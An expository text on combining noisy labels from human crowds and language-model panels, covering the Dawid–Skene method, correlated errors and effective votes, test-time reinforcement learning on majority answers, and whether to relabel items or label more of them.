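1. Guess the true labels, starting with the majority vote on each item.
2. Score every labeller against the guesses. With two labels, this gives two numbers per person: how often they recognise abusive comments and how often they recognise harmless ones. Also count how common each label seems to be.
3. Guess the true labels again. For each item, multiply the frequency of a label by the probability that each labeller would have answered as they did if that label were correct. Comparing the results for the two labels gives the probability that the item is abusive.
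4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities as the new guesses, and stop when the numbers no longer change.

Statisticians call this the EM algorithm, short for expectation–maximisation. Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure".

One round of scoring isn't enough for the three labellers above (A, B and C), each modelled with a single accuracy. All three agree on 44% of items, A disagrees with the other two on 12%, B on 14% and C on 30%. Scored against the majority, their accuracies appear to be 0.88, 0.86 and 0.70, which is too high for B and C because each helped to choose the answers. With these scores, A seems to be right in only 34% of the cases where A disagrees with both others. A second round of scoring gives 0.865, 0.837 and 0.633, and further rounds move the scores slowly towards the true values. At the true values, A is right in 60% of those cases, so the final labels always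 follow A and are right 90% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the majority.

### What the method assumes, and the inverted solution

The Dawid–Skene method still assumes that labellers err independently. It also assumes that a labeller's error rates are the same for every item with the same true label, so it treats a sarcastic insult as no harder to label than a plain one. If most labellers misread sarcasm, the few who understand it will disagree with the consensus, and the method will underestimate their accuracy.

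Each labeller must also have labelled enough items. With K possible labels, the full method estimates K(K − 1) numbers for each labeller, which is 2 for two labels and 90 for ten. Li and Yu warn that this often overfits small datasets, meaning the estimates reflect chance patterns. They describe simpler versions, including one that estimates a single accuracy for each labeller.

As in the previous section, the votes alone can't distinguish accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 from the inverted solution, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The result depends on where the calculation starts, and starting from the majority vote leads to the solution in which most labellers are usually right. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, expect the inverted solution when more than half of the labels are wrong. The majority vote is then mostly wrong too,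 so the calculation starts near the inverted solution and becomes more confident in it. A handful of gold items is enough to detect this if most labels are clearly wrong.

### How much weighting gains on human labels

Wullschleger and colleagues compared simple voting with 11 other ways of merging labels on six human-labelled datasets, checking the results against expert answers. The table gives the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, balances missed items against false alarms and is close to accuracy on these data. The spread is the standard deviation of the labellers' accuracies.

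| Dataset | Labels per item | Spread (points) | Simple vote | Dawid–Skene | Best of all methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 4.2 | 24.4 | 0.694 | 0.771 | 0.798 |
| Film reviews | 5.6 | 17.2 | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.918 |
| Lookalike animals | 5.0 | 14.6 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.846 |
| Textual implication | 10 | 12.4 | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Small images (CIFAR10N) | 3 | 6.2 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.915 |
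| Small images (CIFAR10H) | 51 | 5.7 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

Dawid–Skene clearly beat simple voting on the three datasets whose labellers differed most. On textual implication, its gain could have been due to chance, and on CIFAR10N it was slightly but reliably worse. The last column makes the alternatives look better than they would be in practice, because a requester can't know in advance which method will do best. When the team replaced some labellers' answers on the animal photographs with random ones, the advantage over simple voting grew with the number of labellers affected.

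In the music data, estimating each labeller's accuracy was useful but difficult. The simple vote was right on 69.7% of items, while the average labeller scored 73.3%. The vote could do worse than the average labeller because that average counts everyone equally, while a few people gave many of the labels and were probably less accurate. The full Dawid–Skene method estimates 90 numbers for each labeller, but labellers gave only 67 labels each on average. Dawid–Skene still beat the simple vote by almost eight points, but methods that estimate far fewer numbers per labeller did better.

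Purificato and colleagues found a similar pattern with Li and Yu's weighted vote, which repeatedly rescores labellers against the current result. On two datasets with 20 labels per item, it was exactly as accurate as the simple vote. On four datasets with three to five labels per item, it was 1.0 to 9.2 points more accurate, with the largest gain again on the music data.

Simple voting is often nearly as accurate as weighted voting because the weights seldom change the outcome. With three labels, a weighted vote can differ from a simple one only if one labeller's weight exceeds the other two combined. Labellers with accuracies of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.85 have weights of 0.85, 1.10 and 1.73, so any two of them still outvote the third. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested this in a simulation with 12 artificial labellers. At three votes per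 item, programs trained on reliability-weighted labels did no better than those trained on majority labels, while Dawid–Skene labels, which also account for the categories each labeller tends to confuse, improved the score by 1.2 to 1.8 points.

With many labels, the simple and weighted votes may both already be almost perfect. With fewer, the gain from weighting depends on how unequal the labellers are. Gao and colleagues prove that in large crowds the simple vote's error shrinks as fast as possible only if all labellers are equally accurate. By their formulas, if half the crowd has p = 0.75 and half has p = 0.85, a simple vote needs about 6% more labels than the weighted vote to reach the same very low error. If the two halves have p = 0.6 and p = 0.9, it needs about 58% more.

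Weighting votes also can't correct mistakes that most labellers share. This limitation matters most when the labellers are language models. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026), Dawid–Skene was not significantly better than the simple vote on any of four benchmarks and was significantly worse on at least two.

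## How well does the formula predict real crowds?

Snow and colleagues bought ten labels for every item, so their 2008 data can be used to check the binomial formula directly against real crowds. On one of their tasks, the crowd made about 13 times as many mistakes as the formula predicts.

### Ten labels per item

The task was textual entailment, in which a labeller reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. For example, "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump", but not from a report that the government plans to raise the price of oil. Snow and colleagues took a majority vote of the ten labels for each pair, breaking ties at random, and the result matched the expert label 89.7% of the time.

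According to *Generative Models for Learning from Crowds* (2017), 164 people supplied these labels, and their average accuracy was 83.7%. A majority vote over ten labels with random tie-breaking is as accurate as a vote over nine, so the formula predicts that the vote will be right 99.2% of the time. The actual vote was right 89.7% of the time.

Measurement problems may explain part of the gap. The 83.7% is an average over labellers, and a few of them did much of the work. If those few were less accurate than the rest, the labels were right less than 83.7% of the time on average. The expert labels also contain mistakes. Experts agreed with one another on 91% of items in one part of the data and 96% in another, which by the agreement formula means that each expert was right about 95% to 98% of the time. But even if the average label were right only 80% of the time and 5% of the expert labels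 were wrong, the measured accuracy would be about 93%. The average label would have to be right only 70% of the time for independent errors alone to produce 89.7%.

Snow and colleagues also used gold items to estimate each labeller's error rates and weighted the votes accordingly. This raised accuracy on the entailment task by an average of 4.0 points across crowds of two to ten. If the errors had been independent, a simple majority vote of ten labellers would have left less than one point to gain.

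The crowd did better on two other tasks. In the first, labellers judged which event happened first for 462 pairs of verbs from news text, and the vote of ten matched the experts 94% of the time. In the second, they read 177 passages containing the word "president" and judged whether it meant the head of a company, the US president or the head of another country. The vote disagreed with the experts on only one passage, about the Egyptian president visiting Libya. The experts had wrongly labelled him the head of a company, and nine of the ten labellers rejected that label. With this error corrected, the crowd's score was 100%.

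Majority voting can work well even when its accuracy doesn't match the formula's prediction. In *Truth Inference at Scale*, Li (2019) found that it did very well on crowdsourced datasets with at least five labels per item and mostly careful workers, outperforming most of the more elaborate methods for merging labels.

### Items that fool most of the crowd

The *Bluebirds* dataset (2010) has 39 yes-or-no labels for each of 108 photographs of birds. *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021) puts the average accuracy of its labellers at 63.6%. If they erred independently, a majority of 39 would be right about 96% of the time. But the majority is wrong on roughly a third of the photographs.

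People also tend to make the same wrong choice. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports that when labellers disagree in CIFAR-10H, a set of small images with about 50 human labels each, their second most common answer is usually a related category. For example, they confuse deer with horses and cats with dogs. If enough labellers mistake a deer for a horse, the majority vote will be wrong.

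Some shared mistakes come from the text or the instructions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated the labelling from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. Three doctoral students, 165 crowd workers and 13 language models worked from the same instructions. The texts that divided the students also divided the crowd workers and the models. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, the students agreed more with one another and with the models. A requester can therefore remove some shared errors before buying labels by finding the items that divide a small trial group and rewriting the unclear instructions.

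### When everyone gives the same answer

A simple model shows how much damage shared mistakes can do. Suppose that on a fraction c of items, all the labellers give the same answer, perhaps because the wording pushes everyone the same way. That common answer is right with probability p. On the remaining items, the labellers err independently, and the majority is right with the binomial probability q. Overall accuracy is then

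c·p + (1 − c)·q.

With p = 0.7 and c = 0.3, a majority vote over five labels has an accuracy of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.837 = 0.796, instead of the 0.837 that the formula predicts for independent labellers. Each labeller is still right 70% of the time, so scoring them one by one on gold items would not reveal the difference.

As more labels are added, q approaches 1, so accuracy approaches

1 − c(1 − p).

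In the example, this ceiling is 0.91 because everyone gives the same wrong answer on the other 9% of items. The table shows the accuracy for p = 0.7.

| Share of items with a common answer (c) | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels | 9 labels | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.901 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.700 | 0.776 | 0.823 | 0.881 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.700 | 0.759 | 0.796 | 0.841 | 0.91 |
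| 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.742 | 0.768 | 0.801 | 0.85 |

With few labels, a moderate c lowers accuracy only slightly. At c = 0.1, the loss with three labels is less than one percentage point. The loss grows with the number of labels, so a formula that works well enough for choosing between one label and three can be badly wrong for 15 labels.

The model is too crude to describe Snow's crowd. For a majority of ten to be right 89.7% of the time with labellers who average 83.7%, c would have to be 0.61. That would mean ten strangers all gave the same answer for a shared reason on three items out of five, which is hard to believe. A few misleading items are a more plausible explanation. If labellers are right 30% of the time on a tenth of the sentence pairs and 89.7% of the time on the rest, their average accuracy is still 83.7%, and a majority of ten is right 90.9% of the time, close to the real 89.7%.

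### The effective number of votes

Statisticians often measure shared errors by their correlation, ρ. Each labeller gets a 1 for every wrong label and a 0 for every right one, and ρ is the correlation between two labellers' scores across many items. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make mistakes on the same items. In the common-answer model, ρ equals c.

If n labellers have equal accuracy and errors with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the share of correct votes is

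p(1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For independent labellers, it would be p(1 − p)/n. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would give the same variance:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. With five labels and ρ = 0.3, the effective number of labels is 2.3. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a thousand labels are worth only about 3.3 independent ones.

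*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent votes a set of human labels is worth, using ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels for each item. The items come from three datasets about what follows from a text, and a label counts as wrong if it differs from the majority of the 100. Ten labels were worth 5.8 independent votes on one dataset, 4.8 on another and 4.0 on the third, which means average correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. Kohli drew the ten labels at random from each item's 100, so the correlation comes entirely from some items being more confusing than others.

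The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose each labeller decides separately whether to copy an opinion leader, such as a popular website, instead of all giving a common answer at once. The leader is right with the same probability p as everyone else. Karge (2026) shows in *Bridging Dependence* that if each labeller copies with probability π, the correlation between any two labellers' votes is π².

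With five labellers, p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3, each labeller copies the leader about 55% of the time. The effective number of votes is 2.3, as in the common-answer example, but the majority is right 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.6% in that example. With unlimited labellers, the figures are 70% and 91%. When the leader is wrong, each labeller is right only 32% of the time, so a large crowd nearly always makes the same mistake as the leader.

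The effective number of votes can also underestimate the majority's accuracy. If each labeller copies the leader 25% of the time, ρ is 0.0625, and the effective number of votes can never exceed 16. A majority of 16 independent votes would be right about 95% of the time. But the majority of a large enough crowd is almost certain to be right, because each labeller is still right with probability 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 even when the leader is wrong.

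Even with three labellers, the correlation isn't enough to predict the majority's accuracy. Let s be the probability that two given labellers are both right, and t the probability that all three are. The majority is right with probability 3s − 2t. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) points out that p and ρ determine s but not t. A requester can use the effective number of votes as a warning that labels overlap, but needs gold items to find out how accurate the vote is.

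### Panels of language models

Kohli put together a panel of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labelled 1,000 items from each of the three ChaosNLI datasets. The correct answer for each item was the majority of its 100 human labels. The models also judged 1,000 items from RewardBench, which tests how well a model picks the better of two responses.

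To calculate what independent models would achieve, Kohli measured how often each model confused each label with each other label, separately for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. A simulation then drew the nine votes independently, using those error rates. The comparison therefore allows for some items being harder for people than others.

| Dataset | Vote of nine models | Best single model | Predicted if independent | Effective votes |
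|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one text imply, contradict or leave open another?) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI (same question, different sentences) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI (which of two explanations fits?) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench (which of two answers is better?) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On MNLI, the nine models were worth about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and on 29 of these they chose the same wrong label. If their errors were independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on less than one item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so if people skipped human review of unanimous labels on similar data, they could expect about one in eleven of those labels to be wrong.

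The common-answer model again fits poorly. The average error correlation on MNLI was 0.39. With c = 0.39, the model gives an accuracy of about 84%, but the actual accuracy was 72%. Errors concentrated on particular items lower accuracy more than the average correlation suggests.

The usual ways of making the models' votes more independent helped little. Five models provided 90% of the effective votes of all nine. Choosing one model from each company didn't help, because the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Changing the wording of the question or the order of the labels left the effective number of votes almost unchanged. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their mistakes more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI to 69.2%.

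Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy on known items raised the MNLI score from 72.0% to 72.2%. Dawid–Skene lowered it to 70.7% but raised the AlphaNLI score by 0.8 points.

Kohli counts the majority human answer as correct, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But this can't explain everything, because differences in how much people disagreed on items accounted for only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI. The panel also scored below the best model on RewardBench, where the correct answers don't depend on a human vote.

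A test with fixed correct answers and newer models gave a similar result. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct option out of four. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them. Four models beat it, the best being Gemini 3.1 Pro at 90.5%. The models' average accuracy was 74.6%, and a majority vote of 15 independent voters with that accuracy would be right more than 98% of the time.

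When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the requester couldn't tell which model was right without already knowing the answer.

Some of these shared mistakes came from flaws in the questions. Two of the hardest questions referred to a government resolution that the models hadn't been given, and a third depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent for their training data. Another had an answer option that gave one percentage in words and a different one in figures. A careful requester could remove such questions. Other mistakes, such as those on questions where the correct option was "none of the above", seem to come from a habit that many models share.

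In the most extreme case, a panel can be worth barely more than one vote. Zhang recorded daily "buy" or "sell" recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek for 24 large stocks between February and November 2026. When all three rated the same stock in a calm market, they all recommended "buy" 97% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes their three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas independent voters would have been right 64.9% of the time. The record covers one market over less than a year, but it shows that models can share a general lean towards one label as well as mistakes on particular items.

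Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested whether a better model of shared errors could predict a panel's performance. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks: checking facts, checking solutions to mathematics problems, reviewing computer code and spotting common misconceptions. They measured error rates and correlations on half the items, then predicted how serious panels' mistakes would be on the other half. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, the predictions that assumed independent errors scored 0.840 and those that included the measured correlations scored 0.967.

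In their model, a vote is wrong when a hidden score falls on the wrong side of a cutoff, and the hidden scores of different models are correlated. Even an unlimited panel then has an error rate of

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √r),

where r is the correlation between the hidden scores, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For openly available models from different families, r averaged about 0.58 to 0.60. (The correlation between hidden scores is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves.) With p = 0.8 and r = 0.58, a panel of any size is still wrong about 13% of the time, compared with 20% for a single model.

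### When a panel does help

A vote across models usually beats the average member, even when it loses to the best one. On MNLI, the models averaged 67.5% accuracy and their vote reached 72.0%. On Colombian law, the vote beat the average model by almost ten points. A requester who has no gold items and would otherwise pick a model blindly is therefore likely to gain from taking a vote across several.

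This helps reconcile Kohli's results with those of Verga and colleagues (2024), who found that panels of small, varied models were better judges than a single large one across six datasets. Kohli's explanation is that the earlier study compared the panel with the average individual judge, whose quirks a vote can cancel. In Kohli's data, several weaker judges voted alongside a few good ones. Removing one model improved the MNLI panel in six of nine cases.

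A requester can also choose which labellers vote. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, labelled 97,696 posts about the 2024 US election for conspiracy claims, hate speech and three other kinds of content. They tried six models and took a majority vote of the three best. On a sample of 1,000 posts that crowd workers had also labelled, the models found between 68% (satire) and 90% (speculation) of the posts that the people had put in each category. The comparison shows that the labels are usable, but not whether the three models together were better than the best one alone.

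Some panels do better because their members exchange arguments before voting. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) compared four such systems on mathematics and general knowledge questions. With a majority vote at the end, the systems averaged about 56% accuracy, compared with 48.6% for a single answer with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers then replaced the vote with a model that read the reasoning where the answers diverged and judged which side had the better evidence. This added about three points, partly because the model could side with a correct minority.

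### Asking one model again

A cheaper way to get several votes is to ask one language model the same question repeatedly. Its answers can differ because language models usually choose their words with some randomness.

Li and Hai ran each model three times with random variation switched on. On yes-or-no judgements, a majority of the three runs did hardly better than a single run, and the hidden scores of two runs typically had a correlation close to 1.

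Repeated answers are more useful when the model has to work through a problem. Yang and colleagues tested self-consistency, which draws several reasoned solutions from one model and keeps the most common final answer. It raised accuracy from 74.2% to 80.8% on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and from 61.6% to 68.3% on a broad test of knowledge (MMLU). In a long calculation, the model can make random mistakes at many steps, and different attempts go wrong in different places. On harder competition problems, where a single answer was right about 12% of the time, voting added less than one percentage point.

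With enough answers from one model, the majority vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often, so the labels become more consistent even if that answer is wrong. If a model answers a yes-or-no item correctly 30% of the time, two separate answers agree 58% of the time. Two separate majority votes of nine answers each agree 82% of the time, but each vote is right only 10% of the time.

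For *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Jingyuan Liu (2026) wrote 20 versions of one instruction for sorting questions by the kind of answer they require, such as a person, a place or a number. The versions meant the same thing, but GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the wording. Taking a majority vote over ten wordings raised the agreement between one set of labels and another from 0.71 to 0.95 and increased accuracy by about 9%.

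On a second task, the models rated the truth of political statements on a six-step scale. They chose the exact rating only about 30% of the time, and changing the wording made little difference. The mistakes seem to come from what the models know or believe, so rewording doesn't expose them. Liu warns that voting "does not necessarily improve correctness" and may reinforce a consistent mistake. In social science, where researchers often report agreement as evidence of quality, a vote over many wordings could make poor labels look reliable.

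### Training on the majority answer

*TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own repeated answers to unlabelled problems. The model answers each problem many times, and the method treats the most common answer as correct. It rewards every attempt that ends in that answer, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. The process then repeats with the updated model.

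Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained three small models in this way, with 64 answers per problem. Average scores on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 19.3% to 57.6% for Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, from 36.3% to 42.3% for a larger but older Qwen model, and from 17.3% to 24.1% for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B.

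Most of the gain came from problems that the models could already solve. Lin, Kuai and colleagues followed each problem through training and found that the majority answer was correct throughout for 44.5% of them. Training taught the model to give in a single attempt the answer it had previously given most often over many attempts. Only 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, and the model got worse on 21.6%.

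The losses come from a feedback loop. When a wrong answer wins the vote, the method rewards it, which makes it more common and more likely to win the next vote. Correct answers are reinforced in the same way. When a correct and a wrong answer are almost equally common, training can push the model towards either one. If a model gives the correct answer 45% of the time and one wrong answer 55% of the time, the correct answer still wins a vote of 64 answers about one time in five. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that on some problems the chosen label may change if the model answers again.

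The loop appeared in Llama's training on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Among the problems that ended up wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none by the last third of training. Once a wrong answer had become the majority, the model rarely recovered. By the end, it had got worse on 53.8% of the problems and had learned to solve 0.2%. Its overall score still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because gains on other problems outweighed the losses. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8% of the same problems, since its majority answer was already right on most of them.

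A requester who sees only the average score would miss this damage. One warning sign is how often the majority answer to a problem changes from one training step to the next, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers. Lin, Kuai and colleagues found that these changes became frequent early on, then subsided before the test score fell.

Their modified method uses this signal. While the majority answer keeps changing, the method reduces the reward and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes, so that a correct minority answer doesn't disappear too soon. If a disputed problem later settles on one answer, the method skips many of the training updates on that problem. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that the original method's simple majority vote discards every other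 answer, even when one of them is correct.

With the changes, Llama got worse on 28.0% of problems instead of 60.2%, and average scores were about two to five points higher than with the original method. The correct answer must still turn up fairly often, because an answer needs at least 16 votes from 64 attempts to earn the small reward. When the model is almost always wrong, correct answers rarely get that many votes.

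## Is it better to label each item again or to label more items?

With a fixed budget, collecting more labels per item means labelling fewer items. Suppose a requester can afford 3,000 labels from labellers who are each right 70% of the time. One label per item covers 3,000 items, and 70% of the labels are right. Three labels per item cover 1,000 items, and 78.4% of the majority votes are right. Five labels per item cover 600 items, and 83.7% of the majority votes are right. If the requester is training a program on the labels, they must choose between more examples and more accurately labelled ones.

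### What a noisy label is worth

Learning theory gives a way to compare these plans. Suppose a learning algorithm considers many candidate programs and keeps the one that disagrees with the fewest training labels. Each label is right with probability q, and a candidate is wrong on a fraction ε of items. The candidate and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

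(1 − ε)(1 − q) + εq = (1 − q) + ε(2q − 1).

At q = 0.7, a perfect candidate disagrees with 30% of the labels, and a candidate that errs on 10% of items disagrees with 34%. A ten-point difference in true error therefore becomes a four-point difference in disagreement. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that random errors don't change the order of the candidates, so picking the one with the fewest disagreements still works if there are enough examples.

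Chance variation in a candidate's score shrinks with the square root of the number of items. Detecting a difference 0.4 times as large therefore takes 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many items. In general, the number of examples needed grows as

1/(2q − 1)².

No algorithm can avoid this factor in the worst case. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that it applies even to learners that receive their examples in quantum form.

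An item whose label is right with probability q is therefore worth about (2q − 1)² of an item with a certainly correct label. For the 3,000 labels at p = 0.7, this gives:

| Labels per item | Items | Accuracy of the final label (q) | Value of one item, (2q − 1)² | Value of the whole set, in clean items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.700 | 0.160 | 480 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.784 | 0.323 | 323 |
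| 5 | 600 | 0.837 | 0.454 | 272 |

If unlabelled items are free, it is better to label each item only once at every p between one half and 1. A vote of three multiplies 2q − 1 by 1 + 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1.5. An item's value is proportional to the square of 2q − 1, so it grows by a factor of at most 2.25, while the item's cost triples.

### When items cost money

Unlabelled items often cost something, like the pairs of product pages that somebody must extract and line up before anyone can label them. Let u be the cost of one unlabelled item, measured in labels. An item then costs u + 1 with one label and u + 3 with three. If g = (1 + 2p(1 − p))² is the factor by which three votes raise an item's value, the two plans are equally good when g(u + 1) = u + 3, or

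u = (3 − g)/(g − 1).

At p = 0.7, g is 2.016 and the break-even u is 0.97. Three votes therefore overtake one when an item costs about as much as a label. The threshold depends strongly on the labellers:

| Individual accuracy p | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item cost, in labels, at which three votes overtake one | 0.68 | 0.97 | 1.69 | 4.10 |

Buying the third label only when the first two disagree lowers the threshold at p = 0.7 to an item price of about 0.40 times the price of a label. More expensive items justify more votes. If an unlabelled item costs as much as three labels, the same budget buys 750 items with one label each, 500 with three or 375 with five. At p = 0.7, these sets are equivalent to 120, 161 and 170 clean items.

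### What the formula assumes about the learner

The formula describes an idealised learner. It comes from a theorem that Angluin and Laird published in 1988, which assumes that one of the candidate programs is exactly right and that the learner finds the candidate that disagrees with the fewest labels. Diochnos shows that this search is easy for some kinds of program and computationally hard for others. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows an upper limit on the share of wrong labels, although Diochnos describes how to estimate one from a separate set of examples.

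The most important assumption is that labelling errors are random and equally likely for every item. If most labellers miss sarcasm, the program that best matches their labels will miss it too, and labelling more items once each will only make it more likely to learn that mistake. Voting doesn't help with such items either.

The formula also gives the number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy, which is usually far more than a real program needs. It can rank two plans correctly without giving a good estimate of how much better one is. Researchers have therefore tested the choice directly.

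### The first experiments

Sheng and colleagues ran the first systematic tests in 2008, using 12 public datasets of 958 to 8,598 items on subjects such as spam email, thyroid disease and mushrooms. They set aside 30% of each dataset, with its correct labels, for testing. For the rest, they hid the true labels and simulated labellers who were each correct with probability p. They then trained decision trees, programs that classify an item by checking its features one at a time, on the simulated labels. They repeated every experiment ten times.

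In the main comparison, an unlabelled item cost as much as three labels and p was 0.6. One plan gave each new item a single label, and the other gave it a majority vote of five. With the same total spending, voting produced better trees on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. This matches the formula, which gives the five-vote plan about 1.7 times the value of the single-label plan at these prices. The advantage of voting also grew as items became more expensive.

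When unlabelled items were free, the results were mixed. Sheng and colleagues started with a small set of labelled mushrooms, then spent more money either on relabelling them or on single labels for new ones. Relabelling worked better with 100 mushrooms and p = 0.6, but worse with 50 mushrooms and p = 0.8. In the second case, majority voting soon made almost all 50 labels correct, so further relabelling could add little, while new mushrooms still improved the tree.

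The advantage of repeated labelling at p = 0.6 contradicts the formula, under which single labels are always better when items are free. The discrepancy probably comes from using decision trees. A tree can add a question that isolates one mislabelled mushroom and so learn its wrong label, whereas the formula's learner averages errors over the whole dataset.

### Choosing which items to relabel

Giving every item the same number of votes wastes some of them, because many items already have a reliable label. Sheng and colleagues tried sending new labels to the items whose votes were most evenly split, as measured by entropy, which is zero for a unanimous vote and highest for a tie. This worked at first but then did worse than giving every item another label in turn.

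Entropy fails because it measures how mixed the votes are, not how uncertain the label is. If labellers with p = 0.6 vote 600 to 400, the majority label is almost certainly correct, but the votes will always be mixed, so the method keeps requesting more labels for such items. A 3–0 vote has zero entropy, so the method never selects that item again, even though the majority label is wrong 23% of the time at p = 0.6.

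The label-uncertainty score of Sheng and colleagues takes the number of votes into account. It treats the share of labellers who would say "yes" to an item as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely before any votes, and updates these probabilities using the votes. The score is the probability that the true share lies on the opposite side of one half from the observed majority, and calculating it doesn't require an estimate of p.

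| Votes | 2–1 | 3–0 | 4–1 | 6–4 | 600–400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-uncertainty score | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.27 | almost 0 |

The 6–4 and 600–400 votes have the same entropy but very different scores, so new labels go to the item with ten votes.

The model-uncertainty score uses the predictions of models trained on the other items and ignores the votes on the item itself. Sheng and colleagues trained ten decision trees on the current labels and averaged the probabilities of "yes" that the trees gave each item. The score is 0.5 minus the distance between that average and 0.5, so an average of 0.55 gives a score of 0.45, and an average of 0.95 gives 0.05.

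Using either score alone can waste labels on items that the other would rule out. The trees' prediction may be uncertain for an item on which a dozen labellers agree, or confident for one with a 2–1 vote. The combined score is the square root of the product of the two, so it is high only if both the votes and the trees' predictions leave the label uncertain.

To compare the methods, Sheng and colleagues gave every item three labels, then added labels two at a time to the items each method selected. The table shows the average accuracy of the resulting trees over the whole process, at p = 0.6.

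| Method | Average accuracy over 12 datasets |
|---|---|
| Every item in turn | 73.65% |
| Label uncertainty | 76.35% |
| Model uncertainty | 78.77% |
| Both combined | 79.46% |

Choosing items by the combined score beat labelling every item in turn on all 12 datasets, by 3.3 to 9.9 points. Model uncertainty alone was the best method on three datasets but did slightly worse than labelling in turn on two others, so the combined score was the safer choice.

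Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010) argue in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, a longer version of the study, that using model uncertainty to choose which items to relabel improves the labels themselves, as well as finding items that are informative for training. A plausible reason is that a wrong label conflicts with the correct labels of similar items, which leaves the trees undecided about that item.

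These gains come from simulated labellers who were equally accurate on every item. With real labellers, some items stay doubtful because people find them hard or ambiguous, and choosing items by either score will tend to direct labels to those items.

### Flexible learners, labeller accuracy and budget

In 2014, Lin and colleagues studied why relabelling helps only in some cases. They simulated labellers on 12 public datasets, partly different from Sheng's, and trained logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature of an item a weight and adds the weights up. The label budget was half the number of items in each dataset. At p = 0.55, relabelling gave better programs on five of the 12 datasets. Those five had 100 or more features per item, up to 54,877, while the other seven had 60 or fewer.

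The number of features matters because more features make a learner more flexible. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a program learning to identify senior citizens, defined as anyone over 65. A learner that can only choose a cut-off age will place it near 65 even if many labels are wrong, and labelling more people close to 65 will help it more than cleaner labels. A learner that can divide the ages into any number of groups will fit the wrong labels too. It may classify 41-year-olds as senior citizens because one labeller did.

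Theorists measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of items that the learner could label in every possible way. For a method like logistic regression, it equals the number of features plus one. Lin and colleagues calculated the best way to divide 1,000 labels among items, using a more detailed version of the formula above that keeps the factor (2q − 1)² and also includes the VC dimension and several logarithms. As the VC dimension rose, the best plan had fewer items with more labels each.

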